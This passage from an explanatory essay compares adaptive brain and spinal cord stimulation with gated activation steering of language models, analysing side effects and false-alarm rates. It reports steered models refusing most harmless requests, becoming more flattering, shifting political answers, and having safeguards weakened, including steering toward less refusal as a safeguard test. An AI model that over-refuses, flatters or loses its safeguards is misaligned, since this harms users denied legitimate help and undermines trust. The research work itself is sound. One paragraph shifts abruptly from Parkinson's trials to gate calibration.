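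| Condition | Speech intelligibility | Movement score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No stimulation | 67.9% | 28.8 |
| Adaptive | 70.4% | 19.7 |
| Continuous | 60.5% | 31.6 |

Adaptive stimulation was significantly better on both measures, but the voltage evidently didn't suit the continuous stimulation it was compared with. Continuous DBS is an effective treatment, yet patients here moved slightly worse with it than with no stimulation. A neurologist would ordinarily have changed the voltage. Little and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how adaptive stimulation would compare with continuous stimulation tuned separately.

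The doses were also unequal, because adaptive stimulation was on only 42.6% of the time. Continuous stimulation reduced intelligibility by 7.4 points compared with no stimulation. If the harm were proportional to time switched on, adaptive stimulation should have reduced intelligibility by about 3.2 points (0.426 × 7.4), but intelligibility was 2.5 points higher than without stimulation. Perhaps bursts that coincide with high beta do not impair speech, but the study had only eight patients, and they were tired, so it cannot establish that. It also did not test random bursts, which the 2013 trial used to separate the effects of timing and dose.

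In *Acute effects of adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's disease*, Piña-Fuentes, van Dijk and colleagues tested 13 people who were due for a new battery. Their electrodes had been in place for years, so the temporary effects of surgery had worn off. In those whose speech was known to slur under stimulation, intelligibility was significantly lower than with no stimulation when stimulation was continuous (p = 0.009), but not when it was adaptive (p = 0.407). This is encouraging, but a significant result alongside a non-significant one doesn't prove that the two treatments differ, especially in a subgroup drawn from only 13 people. In two patients, tremor came back under adaptive stimulation.

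Evidence from daily life is weaker still. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, the eight-patient study, average dyskinesia was almost identical under constant and adaptive stimulation. The settings suggest that the adaptive mode changed the dose too little to remove many side effects. In patients who kept the same electrode contact, the constant current averaged 2.04 milliamperes, and the adaptive mode varied it between 1.71 and 2.28. The maximum was therefore higher than the constant dose, and the minimum was only a sixth lower.

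### Fewer jolts for pain patients

Spinal cord stimulators offer better evidence, because a cough can turn a comfortable current into a jolt and feedback can correct it within milliseconds. *Improvements in Therapy Experience* (Will, Fishman and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of ECHO-MAC, Medtronic's single-blind trial of ECAP-controlled stimulation. In the trial, 42 patients did everyday activities with and without feedback and rated the sensations. With feedback, 41 felt less overstimulation, and 37 preferred it. Their nerve response also varied less than half as much.

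The trial gives better evidence of how many patients felt a difference than of how large it was. According to a copy of its registration on Syfrah, patients rated each unwanted sensation on a five-point scale during one day in the clinic, and any reduction in a patient's average counted as a success, so a fall from 3.0 to 2.9 would have qualified. The benefit seems to last longer than a day. MedTech Dive reports that in another Medtronic trial, with 28 patients, 89% had significantly less overstimulation and 86% preferred closed-loop stimulation in blinded testing at one month.

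Evoke, the larger pain trial, found no difference in safety between closed-loop and open-loop stimulation. The two findings are compatible because adverse events and unpleasant sensations are different measures. *Long-term safety and efficacy of closed-loop spinal cord stimulation* reports that the most common adverse events in Evoke were leads that moved (nine patients), pain around the implanted generator (five), and muscle spasms or cramps (three). Both groups had the same implant, and no control algorithm can keep a lead in place. A brief jolt during a cough, however, may not be recorded as an adverse event.

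### Problems that the loop adds

Closed-loop stimulation also causes problems of its own, mostly while doctors are adjusting the settings. Medtronic attributes 155 adverse events in ADAPT-PD to adaptive stimulation, which is 30% of all events in the trial and about three for each of the 52 patients who tried it. In most of the events caused by the stimulation itself, Parkinson's symptoms worsened during set-up. All but one resolved after reprogramming, and the exception, according to Medtronic, was insomnia.

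Koeglsperger and colleagues criticise the trial for reporting event counts without accounting for how long patients were at risk. For example, ten events in 60 days of set-up is six times the rate of ten events in 360 days of later use. Without such rates, it is hard to judge how much of the burden is temporary.

In the eight-patient study, the first settings gave some patients too little stimulation, with long periods of stiffness in the morning or muscle contractions at night. Others got too much, with worse dyskinesia or more slurred speech. Four patients had dyskinesia even though the current followed the signal as intended. In one patient, a test in the clinic confirmed that walking raised the measured beta power. The doctors then used the signal from only one side of the brain, lowered the maximum current, and made the device wait 3.6 seconds before responding. Another patient gave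 up on adaptive stimulation because the expected benefit did not justify the burden of extra visits.

Developers can spare users most of this by calibrating a gate on stored prompts before release. Abrupt changes are harder to rule out. Steering that started in the middle of a sentence may have spoiled answers when Cheng and colleagues used their gate without backtracking.

### What steering damages

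Any steered model stops making sense if it is steered strongly enough. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that ten examples are enough to find a steering direction, but vectors built from 100 or more allow stronger steering before the text becomes incoherent. Averaging over more examples removes noise that would push the activations in directions unrelated to the behaviour.

Text can also stay fluent while the model's behaviour changes in ways nobody intended. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured this in three models with 4 to 12 billion weights. They steered each model towards about 50 behaviours in turn, such as thoroughness or initiative. For each behaviour, they found the range of α over which the text did not degenerate, then generated answers at five strengths within it. Another language model scored every answer from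 1 to 4 on 67 behaviours. The side effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is:

side effect = (width of the range of α for i) × (average change in the score for j per unit of α)

If the range is 4 units wide and the score for warmth rises by 0.06 per unit, the side effect on warmth is 0.24 points. The median significant side effect was about that size, at 0.20 to 0.25 points, while steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007. Steering one behaviour significantly changed an average of 22 to 33 others, depending on the model. In the smallest model, steering towards initiative changed 36 others and steering towards detecting harmful intent changed 9.

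About 64% of the variation followed one pattern, a trade-off between long, explanatory answers and terse ones. Many side effects are therefore probably mild and easy to predict. The individual scores are less certain than the overall pattern, because blind human raters reproduced the judge model's ordering for only 4 of 15 main behaviours.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, looked for more serious damage. Their benchmark combines 18 datasets, and they used it on three small models while steering them to make fewer false statements, to show less bias, or to refuse less, the last as a test of how robust the safeguards are. They summarise the unintended changes as:

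entanglement = √(average of the squared changes in all untargeted tests)

If three tests don't change and a fourth falls by 20 points, the entanglement is √(400/4) = 10 points, twice the average change. The measure gives extra weight to large changes, and it counts unintended improvements as well as losses.

Steering affected reasoning the least, with entanglement below 2%. It most affected moral and political judgement, and social behaviours such as flattery and needlessly prolonging a conversation. For these, entanglement exceeded 10% in Llama 3.1 8B, and the worst loss on a social behaviour was 76%. Steering against false statements moved Gemma's political answers up to 28 percentage points to the left and Llama's up to 25 points to the right. Steering against bias changed how often Gemma and Qwen stated falsehoods.

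These results cast doubt on the usual safety check for a steering method, which is to confirm that perplexity and scores on a knowledge test such as MMLU have barely changed. Such tests seem to cover the abilities that steering damages least. A developer who relied on them could fail to notice that a model had become more flattering or that its political answers had changed.

Steering towards refusal is an exception, because its main side effect is easy to see. When Lee and colleagues steered models constantly in this direction, the models refused most harmless requests. Siu and colleagues left the direction out of their benchmark because blanket refusal is a known result. Ong and colleagues cite studies showing that steering for a harmless trait can also weaken a model's safeguards, so developers need to retest those safeguards whatever they steer for.

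#### Predicting which behaviours will change

Ong and colleagues found that comparisons between steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, and that low similarity to the refusal direction was no evidence of safety. Developers sometimes use such comparisons to predict side effects. For example, they expect steering for brevity to leave refusals unchanged if the brevity vector is almost perpendicular to the refusal vector.

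One reason is that side effects can depend on which of two behaviors is steered, while similarity is symmetric. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of the pairs where both were significant.

A better forecast takes account of what the layers do to the vector after the software adds it:

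predicted side effect = (Wv) · r

The vector r holds the weights of a probe for the other behaviour, a few layers after the steered layer. The matrix W predicts activations at that later layer from those at the steered layer. Both r and W come from unsteered text. Suppose v = (1, 0), r = (−0.2, 1), and W turns v into (0.5, 0.8). The dot product of r and v is −0.2, which predicts that the behaviour will weaken. The forecast uses Wv in place of v and gives −0.1 + 0.8 = 0.7, which predicts that the behaviour will strengthen.

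For the largest predicted side effects, this method got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Because it is wrong roughly one time in four, it can help a developer decide what to test first but can't replace the tests.

### How much a gate helps

Siu and colleagues also compared steering with a filter to limit the damage, with no filter, and with a CAST gate in place of the filter. The filter, which was part of the standard setting, excluded any combination of layer and strength that changed the model's next-word probabilities too much on ordinary instructions.

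Removing the filter often more than doubled the side effects. When the target was refusal, the gate kept the full effect of unfiltered steering, with about the same side effects as filtered steering. It also worked well against false statements. But limiting the steering strength had already prevented much of the damage without a gate, so the gate's main advantage was a stronger effect on the target. Even with the gate, Llama became far more biased and made worse moral judgements when steered against one kind of false statement.

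A simple calculation shows what a gate can and can't do. Suppose 2% of prompts put a model in the state that calls for steering, and the gate detects 90% of these and wrongly opens for 3% of the rest. Out of 10,000 prompts:

| | Constant steering | Gated steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that needed steering and got it | 200 | 180 |
| Prompts that did not need steering and got it | 9,800 | 294 |
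| Total steered | 10,000 | 474 |
| Share of steered prompts that did not need it | 98% | 62% |

The gate steers 4.7% of prompts and prevents 97% of the unnecessary steering, even though most of what it steers is still unnecessary. The expected damage to prompts that need no steering is:

damaged answers = (prompts that need no steering) × f × d

Here f is the share of harmless prompts that the software steers, and d is the probability that steering damages an answer. If d is 20%, constant steering damages 1,960 answers and gated steering damages about 59. The gate reduces f from 1 to 0.03 but doesn't change d, so a user whose harmless prompt opens the gate still has a 20% chance of getting a damaged answer.

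Developers may even increase d by steering harder once they have a gate. If doubling α raised d to 60%, the gated model would damage 176 answers, while constant steering at a low strength, with d at 1%, would damage 98. Whether the stronger gated version is worth using depends on how much better it handles the prompts that need steering.

Reducing d requires more precise targeting rather than better timing. In the brain, this means placing the electrode accurately or stimulating through a different contact. In a model, it means building the vector from more examples or steering fewer entries of the activation, as GAPS does. Methods that steer less strongly on uncertain tokens, such as DSAS and the mirror rule, also lower the average harm of a false trigger.

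Adaptive DBS has reduced side effects less than gates have, and the same calculation helps explain why. Patients in ADAPT-PD still received about 85% of their previous stimulation energy.

Persona vectors, a method from 2025, may let developers avoid steering a model while it is in use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that software extracts these directions for character traits from only a written description of the trait. Developers can steer against a trait that a model has picked up in training, or they can steer towards it during training. In the second case, the vector already supplies the trait, so the model doesn't have to learn it to fit the training data. Developers then remove the vector, and no prompt needs steering against that trait. But any side effects of the training are in the weights and can affect every prompt.

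### When the errors fall on one group

An average false-alarm rate can hide large differences between people. Suppose 500 of the 9,800 harmless prompts come from nurses asking about drug overdoses, and the gate wrongly opens for 30% of them, causing 150 false alarms. If the rate for everyone else is about 1.5%, their prompts cause another 144, and the overall rate is 3%. The nurses then get about half of the false alarms, though they send only 5% of the harmless prompts. If errors were independent, a nurse who asked ten such questions would have a 97% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with 14% for anyone else who asked ten questions.

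The nurses would still be better off than under constant steering, which affects every prompt. But a problem confined to a few users barely changes the average, so it is harder to notice than constant steering that ruins everyone's answers.

Real gates make more errors on some kinds of input than on others. In tests by Siu and colleagues, the gate opened too often on questions about bias, because those questions resembled the ordinary instructions used for calibration. Yoo and colleagues found a similar risk for languages other than English, and Kramár and colleagues found one for harmless conversations about security. Developers therefore need false-alarm rates for each topic and language, and have to decide how much extra harm to one group is acceptable in exchange for less harm overall.

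Doctors face a similar problem when a signal suits some patients better than others. In the study by Piña-Fuentes and colleagues, tremor returned in two people because beta doesn't track tremor, so the device reduced their stimulation when they still needed it. In the eight-patient study, average dyskinesia didn't change, but four patients improved and three got worse. Doctors can return a patient to continuous stimulation, but a user whose harmless questions keep opening a gate usually has no such option and may not know that the gate exists.

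### Asking the people affected

In the clinic, patients often weigh the benefits against the side effects themselves. In ADAPT-PD, many patients preferred adaptive stimulation even though they had fewer good hours with it. Koeglsperger and colleagues suggest that one reason may be fewer side effects at particular times of day.

Patients can also prefer continuous stimulation to adaptive stimulation. One patient in the eight-patient study reported better well-being and movement on adaptive stimulation but switched back because walking problems with short, hurried steps kept returning. This symptom mattered most to the patient, but an average over many questions did not capture it.

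Patients' preference is a more trustworthy outcome when they don't know which treatment they are getting, as in ECHO-MAC. Koeglsperger and colleagues recommend collecting patients' ratings alongside other measures, and cite studies in which patients reliably guided the programming of their stimulators using a simple rating scale.

Developers can easily run a blinded version of this test by showing people a steered and an unsteered answer to the same prompt. It would reveal whether steering makes answers clumsy, evasive or needlessly cautious, but it would be a poor test for some of the most common side effects. People often like flattery, so they might prefer the steered answer because steering has made it more flattering. Users also often can't tell that an answer is false, whereas patients can feel their own tremor. Some of the harm falls on people who never see the answer, for example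 when a gate misses a dangerous request.

The results also depend on who takes part. Someone who gets a refusal to a harmless question may leave without giving a rating, just as patients who returned to continuous stimulation dropped out of ADAPT-PD. To reduce this bias, a developer could sample prompts on which the gate opened, taking a fixed number from each topic and language, and ask people who write such prompts to compare the two answers.
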